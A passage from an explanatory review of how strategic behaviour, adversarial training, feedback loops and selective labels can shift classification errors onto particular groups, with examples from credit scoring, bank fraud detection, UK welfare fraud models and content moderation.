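Two groups can be equally honest and still score differently. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of job applications judged by their grammatical errors. Errors count against candidates because careless applicants make more of them. But non-native speakers also make errors because they aren't writing in their first language, so a good candidate from that group looks worse than an equally good native speaker. The researchers found a similar skew in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. This disparity was measured at one point in time, but a stricter threshold does unequal damage when such a disparity exists.

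### Strategic classification

Honest people can respond to a rule too. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers when the people being classified can change their features, at some cost, to get a better decision. In the basic model, the operator publishes a rule, and each person changes enough to pass if the cost is less than the value of passing, which is set at 1. The operator anticipates these changes and picks the rule that will be most accurate after people make them. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for certain kinds of cost, an operator who knows what manipulation costs can be almost as accurate as if nobody could manipulate.

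That result concerns the operator's accuracy. Milli and colleagues asked what the same rule costs the people it judges. They define the social burden of a threshold τ as

burden(τ) = average cost of reaching τ, among people who deserve to pass.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that when an operator gains accuracy by raising the threshold against gaming, the burden on deserving people always rises too. If the deserving members of group B have lower scores than those of group A across the whole range, the difference between the groups' burdens grows as the threshold rises, for a broad class of cost functions. If the groups have identical scores but any given change has κ times the cost for group B, the difference equals (κ − 1) times group A's burden, so it grows with the threshold while the ratio stays fixed at κ.

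With the credit scores, Milli and colleagues assumed that each point gained takes a fixed amount of effort, and found that the difference in burden between the groups rose as the threshold increased from 0 to 100. The scores are real, but the responses are hypothetical, and the calculation doesn't show that any lender raised its threshold for this reason. Burden also measures effort, not errors, but the two are connected because an honest person who can't make the effort, or doesn't know that it is needed, gets rejected.

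Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution might start with a lenient threshold and raise it gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a system. Self-published romance writers, for example, traded tips about Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups. Each increase in the threshold would be small, but if one group started at a disadvantage, the theorem Milli and colleagues prove implies that the difference in burden would grow with every increase.

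Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, examine what happens when one group can manipulate its scores more easily than another. Suppose people with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass, members of group A can inflate their scores by up to 10 points, and members of group B by up to 4. The operator must use one pass mark for everybody. A mark of 54 is right for group B but admits members of group A with true scores as low as 44. A mark of 60 is right for group A but rejects members of group B with true scores between 50 and 56. At 57, the operator wrongly admits some of group A and wrongly rejects some of group B. Hu and colleagues prove, for a more general model, that the operator's best rule wrongly admits some members of the group that can manipulate more easily and wrongly rejects some members of the other group.

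Lowering the disadvantaged group's costs may not help. Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidizing that group leads the operator to adopt a rule that benefits the operator but leaves both groups worse off.

These models fit college admissions better than spam or fraud detection because they treat the applicants themselves as the ones who manipulate. A fraud system faces professional adversaries who are distinct from its honest customers and probably adapt more easily than any of them. Honest members of every group could then end up in group B's position, with the worst losses among those whose scores were already low. Some honest users do adapt. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, describe Black activists who reword inoffensive posts to get them past automated moderation. The activists spend time and effort to get an approval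 that their original posts should have received.

An operator doesn't always have to respond to manipulation by raising its threshold. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior* models people who copy the features of those who qualify, and *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) includes a worked case in which 40% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified. Changing the decision-maker's preferences so that it admits more qualified people reduced both manipulation and unfairness, but left the decision-maker slightly worse off. In this model, manipulation is most common at some intermediate threshold, so an operator whose threshold is below that level discourages manipulation by lowering it further. The parameters were chosen for illustration, so the case shows only that adapting to manipulation need not widen a gap between groups.

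### Training a model to withstand attack

Instead of moving a threshold, an operator can make the model itself harder to fool. The usual method in image recognition is adversarial training, which shares its name with Xia and colleagues' technique for hiding dialect but has a different purpose. The developer alters each training example, within a limit ε, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and then fits the model to the altered examples. In symbols, the aim is to find the model f that minimises

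E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ],

where x is the original example, δ the alteration and y the correct label.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with equal numbers in each of ten classes. They trained the same type of network both normally and adversarially. The table shows error rates on unaltered photographs for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

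| Training | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Rise (points) | 23.5 | 16.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Adversarial training raised the error on unattacked pictures most for cats, and it also protected cats least against attack. Under attack, the ordinary model misclassified every picture in all four classes. Adversarial training cut that error to 34.3% for cars but only to 82.7% for cats. As with the pass mark, whether the disparity grew on unattacked pictures depends partly on the measure. The gap in error between cats and cars tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, while the ratio of cats' error to cars' fell from 6.3 to 5.7.

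Xu and colleagues prove that making a classifier robust can move errors from one class to another, so the drop in average accuracy may not fully explain the wider gap. Their theorem covers two normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. The best ordinary linear classifier already makes more errors on the spread-out class. The best robust one makes still more errors on that class and fewer on the compact class.

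A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why. Let the compact class have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best dividing line is at −0.34, with error rates of 4.8% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out class. If an attacker can shift any example by 0.5 towards the other class, the developer has to plan for classes with means of −1.5 and 1.5. These classes overlap more, and the compact class is so dense in the overlap that the best line moves towards the spread-out class, to −0.08. On unaltered examples, the compact class's error rate falls to 2.8% and the spread-out class's rises to 14.9%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%.

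This experiment provides causal evidence that the dialect studies lack, because the two networks differ only in whether they were trained to resist attacks. But the theorem does not carry over directly to social groups. Cats and cars are the classes the model chooses between, while speakers of a dialect write both harmless and abusive posts. The experiment also uses tiny pixel changes as attacks, and it compares two training methods once rather than following a series of updates. For moderation, the result suggests the hypothesis that robustness training may first increase errors on a group's harmless posts if those posts are more varied than other groups' or if the model represents them as closer to abusive ones.

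### When a model labels its own training data

Human labels are slow and expensive, so an operator may let the current model label most of the new cases used to train the next one. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when people respond strategically to the model. In each round of the simulations, applicants improve their features to meet the latest model's criteria. The operator then adds 2,000 applicants labelled by the model and 100 people labelled by humans to the training data, and retrains.

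For example, the training data might start with two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants then adapt to the model, and it labels all four as qualified, although only three are. Human labellers add one qualified and one unqualified person. The share of "qualified" labels is now seven in ten, up from half, so the next model accepts more people. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round and, if human labels are scarce enough, eventually reaches 100%. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified may fall.

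Their theorem on group fairness assumes two groups that differ in no way except that the human labels underrate one of them relative to the other. It measures unfairness as the difference in acceptance rates, and the result depends on how the model labels new cases:

- If the model gives each case its yes-or-no decision as a label, the underrated group remains worse off until the model accepts everybody.
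- If the model labels cases at random according to its estimated probabilities, so that a person with a 70% score has a 70% chance of the label "qualified", the system stabilises and the gap stays as it was.
- If the operator uses random labelling for the favoured group and yes-or-no labelling for the underrated one, the gap closes, reverses, and then grows in the other direction.

Xie and Zhang therefore propose early stopping, which means treating the groups differently, tracking the gap, and ending retraining when the gap is smallest. In one simulation, the gap was smallest in round 5.

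In systems that face adversaries, an operator that follows the proposal and stops retraining gives fraudsters a fixed target. The proposal also requires knowing each person's group and treating groups differently, which may be unlawful. And the model assumes that applicants who improve their features really do become better qualified, whereas a spammer who learns to look harmless is still sending spam. The drift towards leniency would then mean more missed spam, and an operator would presumably respond by tightening the filter, which leads back to the pass-mark problem. So the theorem shows that a model trained on its own labels can preserve a bias in the original human labels indefinitely, even when the two groups are otherwise identical, but it doesn't show wrongful rejections piling up on one group.

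### People who leave or write differently

Wrongful flags also affect whose posts appear in the next round of training data. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a month's data contain 1,000 harmless and 100 abusive posts with an expression typical of one dialect, so about 9% of posts with the expression are abusive. Half of the harmless writers, tired of wrongful flags, quit or avoid the expression, as creators who adopt coded spellings do, while the abusers keep using it. The abusive share rises to about 17%. A retrained model will treat the expression as stronger evidence of abuse, although every label is correct and abuse hasn't increased.

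Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyse the departures mathematically. The expected number of users from a group in the next round is

(current users) × (share who stay) + (new arrivals),

and the share who stay falls as the model's error on that group rises. Since ordinary training minimises average error, a shrinking group counts for less in each new model. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even a perfectly fair starting point can be unstable. In their simplest case, a model has to predict a single number for two equally large groups, whose true values are −1 and 1. Predicting 0 treats them alike. If a few more users of one group happen to stay, the best average prediction moves towards that group, its members become happier, and more of them stay. With the retention rule in their example, any such imbalance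 grows until the model serves one group only.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 users, with similar accuracy on both. Chance alone started the process, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The researchers also built ten autocomplete systems from different mixtures of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers use them to retype tweets from one variety or the other. The workers said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. The experiment therefore didn't observe anyone actually leaving, and the researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it.

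Hashimoto and colleagues propose training on the worst-served cases instead of the average, which requires no information about group membership. In the autocomplete study, this raised the estimated share of users in the minority group who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. But they point out that cases an adversary has made difficult can look just like a poorly served minority, which is a serious problem for spam and fraud detection. Giving difficult cases more weight may let adversaries steer the model, but discarding suspicious outliers may discard the minority. They leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both problems.

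Equalizing an error rate across groups in every round doesn't necessarily stop users from leaving. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove that under certain conditions, once a group's share of users starts to fall, it keeps falling, even if each new model satisfies a common fairness criterion. The criterion has to match people's reasons for leaving. Equal false positive rates might keep the groups in balance if harmless users leave because of wrongful flags, but they wouldn't address the problem if those users leave because the platform fails to remove abuse aimed at them.

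In all of these models, the departures can happen without an adversary. Adapting to one only adds wrongful flags, which can start or speed up the departures. A study that found a group leaving a platform would still have to show that these flags were the reason.

### Why a fair model can become unfair

Developers often check fairness on data collected before a model goes into use, but people's responses to the model can undo that fairness. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) compare an ordinary classifier, built only for accuracy, with one built to be both accurate and fair. For rules that apply a threshold to a single score, they prove that gaming can make the fair classifier less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair one has the higher threshold.

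Suppose applicants for a selective scholarship have the same score distributions as in the pass-mark example. At a pass mark of 80, 30.9% of group A and 15.9% of group B succeed, a gap of 15.0 points. A mark of 90 looks much fairer, with a gap of 4.4 points, because it excludes many members of group A who had only just passed. If everyone can then inflate their score by up to 15 points, the two marks act like 65 and 75 on the true scores. The gap is still 15.0 points at the mark of 80, but it rises to 19.1 points at the mark of 90. The people whom the stricter mark had excluded were close to it, so they were best placed to pass by inflating their scores.

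Estornell and colleagues simulated gaming on real data about law students, crime in local communities and criminal defendants. With several features per person, fairness reversals were common in the law-school and crime data but infrequent in the defendant data. The theorem probably matters less for a fraud filter that accepts almost everyone. In the example, lowering any pass mark between 50 and 60 narrows the gap, so a fairness constraint would lower the mark and the condition for a reversal would not hold.

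Equalizing one measure of fairness can leave other unfairness in place. Keswani and Celis prove that two groups can have equal acceptance rates while rejected members of one group must do more to change the decision, either because they are further from the threshold or because each change is harder for them. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) includes a related effect in its model, in which a fairness constraint affects groups differently and so may change how each group responds. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) proves that similar individuals can also fare differently under a rule that treats groups alike. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed threshold has this defect when people respond to it, and recommend a partly random rule. Their experiments on real data support it, though a bank might struggle to explain to a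 customer that it had closed an account partly by chance.

Enforcing fairness in every round can also keep a disadvantaged group behind. Xie and Zhang prove that without such a constraint, the group can sometimes overtake the other. If the operator enforces equal acceptance rates each round and people perceive the rule accurately enough, an unconstrained model would still accept the disadvantaged group less often. A lower bar probably gives its members less reason to improve. This result also assumes that responses are benign.

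A model's decisions can also change the outcomes that auditors later use to judge it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives a simulated example of a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, with equal reliability for two groups. Lenders then approve more loans for members of one group whom the model had predicted would not buy a home. Many of them do buy one, so the model's negative predictions become less reliable for that group, even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Mishler and Dalmasso show that error rates can shift in this way, but the share of each group receiving a given prediction cannot. They recommend judging a model against what would have happened without the intervention. For blocked payments, selective labels hide that information.

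### Loops that widen a gap and loops that close it

The self-labelling and departure mechanisms are feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape its later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts such loops by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
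| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What people are really like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | How people appear in the data | A loan changes the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns only from loans it granted |
| Outcome | What happens next | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

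A loop is adversarial when people change themselves or their data to get a better decision. The pass-mark problem begins with an adversarial feature loop, because fraudsters change how they appear without changing what they are. When people leave, they create a sampling loop. Xie and Zhang's process combines a model loop with an individual loop, because their applicants actually improve. Adversarial training becomes part of a loop only if the operator repeats it as attackers respond.

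Feedback loops can widen disparities or reduce them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. When users who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained, the group with less initial interest in the content shrank from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest. Each recommendation produced new, accurate evidence of what users liked, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

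Retraining can correct a mistake if the system's decisions bring in accurate information about the people it misjudged, but it tends to entrench the mistake if those decisions stop the system from getting that information. A platform that carefully reviews flagged posts and trains on the corrected labels is therefore more likely to correct its mistakes than one that closes accounts without review.

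*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, also distinguishes self-fulfilling from self-negating loops. In a self-fulfilling loop, a forecast that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. In a self-negating loop, a forecast that a patient will return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A self-negating loop can still be unfair, because the follow-up care could reach one group more often than another.

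Several loops can run in the same system, and small design choices may determine which one dominates. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for exploring these choices before launch. A developer specifies the options, such as the threshold or whether to retrain, and a range of guesses about how people will respond. The tool simulates each combination many times and ranks the choices by their effect on long-term fairness. The paper applies it to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. The rankings depend on how good the guesses about behaviour are, and an adversary has a strong incentive to behave in ways the developer did not anticipate.

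## What happens when a fraud detector learns from its own decisions?

A bank that refuses to open an account because its model predicts fraud never finds out whether the applicant was honest. It eventually finds out about the applicants it accepts, who either use up their credit and vanish or behave like ordinary customers. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing this problem of selective labels in machine learning, but medical statisticians described a closely related problem in 1983. In that problem, doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, so accuracy estimates based on those patients can be wrong for everyone else.

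When retraining a fraud detector, an operator can leave out the cases the previous model blocked, so the next model learns only from accepted customers, or count them all as fraud, which Pombal and colleagues describe as common practice. Counting them as fraud makes the labelling errors one-sided, because a fraudster the model misses eventually gets the correct label, while an honest applicant it blocks stays labelled as a fraudster.

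AI agents can learn from old decisions in the same way. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks, asks an agent to find thieves among 308 couriers whom a company's risk engine had warned but never deactivated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled earlier couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The model it built from these labels scored 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score measures agreement with the same kind of labels, so a model could earn it partly by copying the old engine's mistakes. Astra's notes called the labels proxies. The prompt had recommended using this history, so the test doesn't show what an agent would choose unprompted. It also reports no results by group.

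### How wrongful blocks multiply

A simple recurrence shows how such labels could drive two groups apart. Let e(t) be a group's false positive rate after t rounds of retraining, and suppose that

e(t + 1) = e(0) + k · e(t).

Here e(0) is the rate the model would have with correct labels, and k is how strongly past false positives create new ones. If k is 0.8, every 100 honest people blocked in one round lead to 80 additional wrongful blocks in the next, because the new model has learned to treat people like them as fraudsters. In this invented example, both groups start at 1%.

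| Round | Group with k = 0.3 | Group with k = 0.8 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.30% | 1.80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.39% | 2.44% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.43% | 3.69% | 2.26 |
| 10 | 1.43% | 4.57% | 3.14 |
| Eventually | 1.43% | 5.00% | 3.57 |

If k is below 1, the rate settles at e(0) / (1 − k), where e(0) is the starting rate. If k is 1 or more, the rate keeps climbing until the formula stops being realistic. Groups with the same k can also diverge if one starts with a higher rate. For example, if k is 0.8 for both groups, starting rates of 1% and 2% rise to 5% and 10%. The ratio stays at two, but the gap grows from one percentage point to five.

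The value of k could plausibly differ between groups. The honest members of one group may look alike in the features the model uses, as recent immigrants with short credit histories might, so a wrong label on one counts against many others. A small group also has fewer accepted customers whose good behaviour could offset the wrong labels. Fraudsters who impersonate one group could start the process by causing the model to block that group's honest members, but once started it can continue without an adversary.

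### Four rounds on a bank's data

Pombal and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, simulated this kind of retraining on more than 500,000 online applications that a large retail bank received over eight months. The models used LightGBM, a popular method that combines many small decision trees.

The researchers trained the first model on three months of applications. They used the fourth month as validation data to choose the best of 50 versions and set a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, and they tested the model on the fifth month. Each later round moved everything forward by a month, so four rounds covered all eight months. After the first round, the researchers stopped using the bank's labels for new training and validation data. Instead, they labeled as fraud every application the previous model had flagged, plus the frauds it had missed. They used the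 bank's labels only to measure the real error rates.

By the last round, the real false positive rate had risen from 8% to 30% for older applicants and was 15% for younger applicants. The operator in the simulation would still have believed that the rate was 5%. The paper describes the rise as three-fold, but its text gives the younger group's rate as 15% in both the first and last rounds. One of those figures must be a misprint, and a starting rate of about 5% would fit. The final gap of 15 points does not depend on the younger group's starting rate, and the paper reports that the gap widened over the four rounds.

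The operator's measurement goes wrong because it relies on the same labels. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply each month and the first model blocks 500 of them. The relabelled data counts those 500 as fraudsters and the other 9,500 as honest. A threshold with a measured false positive rate of 5% flags 475 of the 9,500. If the new model also flags everyone resembling the first 500, it blocks 975 honest people in total, or 9.75%. Two more rounds raise the real rate to 14.3% and then 18.5%, while the measured rate stays at 5%. One group's rate can be much higher than these overall rates. Pombal and colleagues show in a poster that wrong labels entered the validation data one round before they entered the training data. Their second model had therefore learned from correct labels, but they set its threshold using validation data with wrong ones.

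The researchers also tried a common remedy, giving each age group its own threshold so that both had a 5% false positive rate on the validation data. The gap in real rates still tended to widen. The invented example suggests why. If a new model flags a share q of the honest people who resemble those blocked before, each group's real rate follows

e(t + 1) = 5% + (q − 0.05) · e(t),

which is the earlier recurrence with k equal to q − 0.05. A group with q at 95% goes from 5% to 17.2% in three retrainings, while a group with q at 35% reaches only 7.1%. The validation data would show perfect equality at every step, because the wrongly blocked people have dropped out of the calculation in both groups.

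Dropping the oldest training data, which companies often do to save storage and computing, seemed to bring the real false positive rate closer to what the operator believed it was, but it widened the gap between older and younger applicants. An operator who judged the change by the overall rate would have considered it an improvement.

This experiment comes closer to demonstrating a cumulative shift than the dialect studies or the one-off robustness tests do, because it tracks two groups' error rates across successive versions of a model. The applications and the customers' ages came from a real bank, but the researchers simulated the retraining. They assumed that the operator labels every blocked applicant a fraudster and that no appeal ever corrects a label. A bank that investigates some of its blocks would presumably see a smaller effect. The researchers also report no parallel series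 of models trained on correct labels, so ordinary month-to-month changes could explain part of the rise. If the bank's earlier controls had blocked some of these applications, even the labels the researchers treat as true may contain the same kind of mistake. Under these assumptions, the experiment shows a growing disparity, which the researchers attribute to the reuse of blocked cases, but it does not test whether adapting to fraudsters caused any of the growth.

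### What wrong labels do to a group

In a companion paper, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared two groups that differed only in their label errors. They randomly assigned the bank's applicants to two invented groups, A and B, with equal fraud rates. They then relabelled honest members of A as fraudsters until A appeared twice as fraudulent as B, but left the test data correct. Models trained on these labels flagged honest members of A more often. The researchers repeated the test on ten versions of the data, each with a new random assignment.

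Wrong labels can also help a group. When group A really did have twice the fraud rate and the researchers relabelled some of its fraudsters as honest until the two groups appeared equal, the models' error rates tended to even out. The effect therefore depends on which way the labels are wrong, and counting blocked cases as fraud makes them wrong in the harmful direction. The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels lead to wrongful flags, which is one step of the loop, but its models never produced the labels for a later round of training.

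Researchers often test repairs under easier conditions. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct faulty labels, uses a public dataset of bank-account fraud and adds errors equally to fraudulent and honest labels. When a detector learns from its own blocks, the label errors run in only one direction and are concentrated among people its predecessor rated as risky. In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) adjusted the training data for the bank's applications to reduce differences between age groups. This improved fairness measures by up to 40 points and lowered the share of fraud caught by less than one point. But they trained on the first six months and tested on the last two, without retraining in between. The group thresholds also looked successful before retraining, so a good result on one split is weak evidence that a repair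 will last.

### When fraudsters adapt within one group

Pombal and colleagues explain that criminals who commit account-opening fraud tend to impersonate older people, who have larger credit lines to exhaust, and to give fake email addresses. A suspicious address is therefore a better clue to fraud among applicants who claim to be older. If fraudsters learn to create convincing addresses, a model that relied on this clue gets worse mainly for that group.

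Their other experiment simulated such a change. The researchers again assigned applicants to two invented groups of equal size with equal fraud rates. They added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group during the first six months but were useless in the last two months, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to avoid detection. They trained 50 LightGBM models and compared the results with those from two alternative scenarios, one in which the fraudsters never adapted and one without the artificial features.

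When the fraudsters adapted, the models that had performed best became less effective and less fair, and did worse than models that had never had the artificial features. The researchers call these models "lazy" because they had relied on the easy clues and failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. An operator who chose a model by its past performance would therefore have ended up with one that was no longer the best or the fairest.

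Unlike the retraining experiment, this one links a change in disparity to adversaries, because the researchers altered only the fraudsters' behaviour. But they invented the change and chose its severity. They also never retrained the models, and an operator that did would presumably drop the useless clues. The experiment shows harm arising between updates, but not whether it would build up over several. The paper measures fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher, and this ratio doesn't show which group ended up worse off.

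*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection* does identify who loses when fraudsters in one group are harder to detect than those in the other. Honest members of that group face more wrongful flags, even though its fraudsters also escape more often. This may seem odd, since more false positives often accompany fewer false negatives. The link is precision, the share of flags that are correct. For any group,

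false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the share of applications that are fraudulent. Suppose p is 1% in both groups. In one, the model catches 70% of fraud and 15% of its flags are correct, which gives a false positive rate of 4.0%. In the other, fraudsters imitate honest customers better, so the model catches only 50% and 8% of its flags are correct. The false positive rate there is 5.8%. Honest people in the second group are paying for the skill of the criminals who imitate them.

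Hiding group membership from the model made the disparity in wrongful flags worse in this test. In a different test, where the groups differed only in how common fraud was, hiding it had been enough to balance the error rates. Random forests, another method based on decision trees, had been the fairest of the algorithms in other tests but were the least fair here. A remedy or algorithm that works well against one source of disparity could therefore fail once fraudsters in one group improve. All of these comparisons fixed the fraudsters' skill in advance rather than letting it change over time.

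### Learning only from accepted customers

Leaving blocked cases out of the training data avoids labelling honest people as fraudsters, but a model can still grow more confident in a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple case. Translated into lending, nine in ten applicants are of type L and one in ten is of type R, and all of them would repay a loan. The model's one setting controls how strongly it prefers R to L. If the lender could see what every applicant would do, retraining would set the preference to zero, and the lender would accept everybody. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference for R accepts only R and sees every loan repaid, so retraining raises the preference to its maximum. The lender never lends to type L, so it gets no evidence that could correct the mistake.

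Nobody in the example changes behaviour, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, meaning one that is still the best choice for the population after people have responded to it. That result assumed the operator sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when the operator sees outcomes only for accepted cases, a retrained model can end up as far from the stable one as its settings allow.

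One solution is to assume limits on how much rejected applicants could differ from accepted ones. In a fraud setting, suppose 4% of accepted applicants at the pass mark turn out to be fraudsters, and the fraud rate can change by at most one percentage point for each point of score. The fraud rate among applicants three points below the mark must then be between 1% and 7%. The operator trains the detector on real outcomes for accepted applicants and on the worst case within the limits for rejected ones. The limits are tight near the pass mark but loose far below it, where no accepted applicants are similar enough to compare.

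Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants, starting from the credit scores of Black and white Americans. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest to the model a lender would have if it could see every outcome. Adding data from earlier rounds barely improved an ordinary model trained on accepted cases. Using their method requires knowing how quickly the risk can change with the score. A lender can't learn this from accepted cases alone, so the researchers also tested an estimate based on a few randomly accepted applicants.

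The simulation modeled borrowers whose credit scores respond to lending decisions, with no fraudsters trying to deceive the model. If fraudsters change tactics after each update, past outcomes are less informative about current applicants, and the limits must be wider. The researchers also trained the models to give both racial groups similar scores, so the study compares ways of keeping such a system stable and does not measure how selective labels affect wrongful rejections.

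*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which addresses group fairness more directly, shows that simple ways of dealing with missing labels do not guarantee fairness over time. Its method estimates fairness from observed outcomes and predictions of the missing ones, and corrects for bias in those predictions. In partly synthetic tests, the method came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every outcome. As in the lending simulation, the operator needs some basis for judging the people it has turned away.

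### Welfare fraud systems

Public agencies have published some evidence on how fraud detection affects different groups, but it rarely includes false positive rates for successive versions of a model.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which came to light in 2021, the tax authority had unlawfully used citizenship in fraud investigations and had included it as a risk factor in its risk-assessment model, according to Weerts and colleagues. Applicants of other nationalities faced excessive checks, and the authority wrongly accused many of them of fraud. An explicit risk factor like this can create a disparity from a system's first day, before any retraining or adaptation by fraudsters. Weerts and colleagues also warn that a feedback loop can amplify the harm when one group is overrepresented in the training data. Showing that this happened in the Dutch system would require error rates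 for successive versions of the model.

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A data-protection assessment by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cites 97,780 suspected cases of advance fraud by the end of 2019. The department now uses a machine-learning model to refer risky requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) examines requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. The table compares each age group with people aged 35 to 44, and counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

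| Age | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 35–44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff upheld a smaller share of those referrals. If the staff were right, wrongful referrals per request were more than 2.8 times as common in the older group. The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of cases. The model also referred foreign nationals 2.27 times as often as British nationals, and staff upheld about the same share of referrals for both, so wrongful referrals were more than twice as common among foreign nationals.

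A wrongful referral here does much less damage than a blocked bank account, because the median delay for an advance that staff eventually approved was one day. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about unfair treatment. It treats a group's higher referral rate as a good outcome when staff also uphold more of that group's referrals, but that test doesn't measure how often honest members of the group are referred.

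Adversaries were clearly part of the reason for using the model, and they may contribute to the disparities. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble genuine ones from a particular group, just as criminals can pose as older bank customers. The published figures can't separate this effect from other explanations, such as the model being less accurate for older claimants.

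Retraining is mainly a proposed remedy in this case. DWP says that the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, and that staff retrain it when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The 2025 assessment led to a decision to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis. Selective labels should be less of a problem than in the bank simulation, because staff review both the requests that the model flags and a random sample of those it considers low-risk, without being told which are which. Staff could still refuse a request by mistake, for instance if an honest person can't produce the right documents, and the next model could learn from that mistake.

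Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, also found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Together, the two analyses suggest that disparities by age and nationality persisted from one assessment to the next. They don't show that the gaps grew, and neither isolates the effect of an update. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog looked into possible discrimination by nationality in the processing of advances and closed the case with no further action.

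In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review and leaves the decisions to staff.

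## Have updates to working platforms shifted errors onto particular users?

Researchers have audited or tested moderation on Twitter, Instagram, Wikipedia and Twitch, and have studied spam detection using Yelp reviews. Each study documents part of the process by which updates could shift errors onto a group. None tracks a group's error rate across successive versions of a working system, so none meets even the first of the three requirements for demonstrating a cumulative shift.

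### Twitter's model for borderline abuse

In 2021, Twitter (now X) used a machine-learning model to score English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning insults, malicious swearing and other content that might harm people without breaking the platform's rules. If a tweet scored above the threshold, Twitter stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow its author, but didn't remove it. Twitter also used the scores to help rank replies and to decide when to ask users to reconsider a post before sending it. A wrongly flagged tweet therefore reached fewer readers, probably without its author noticing.

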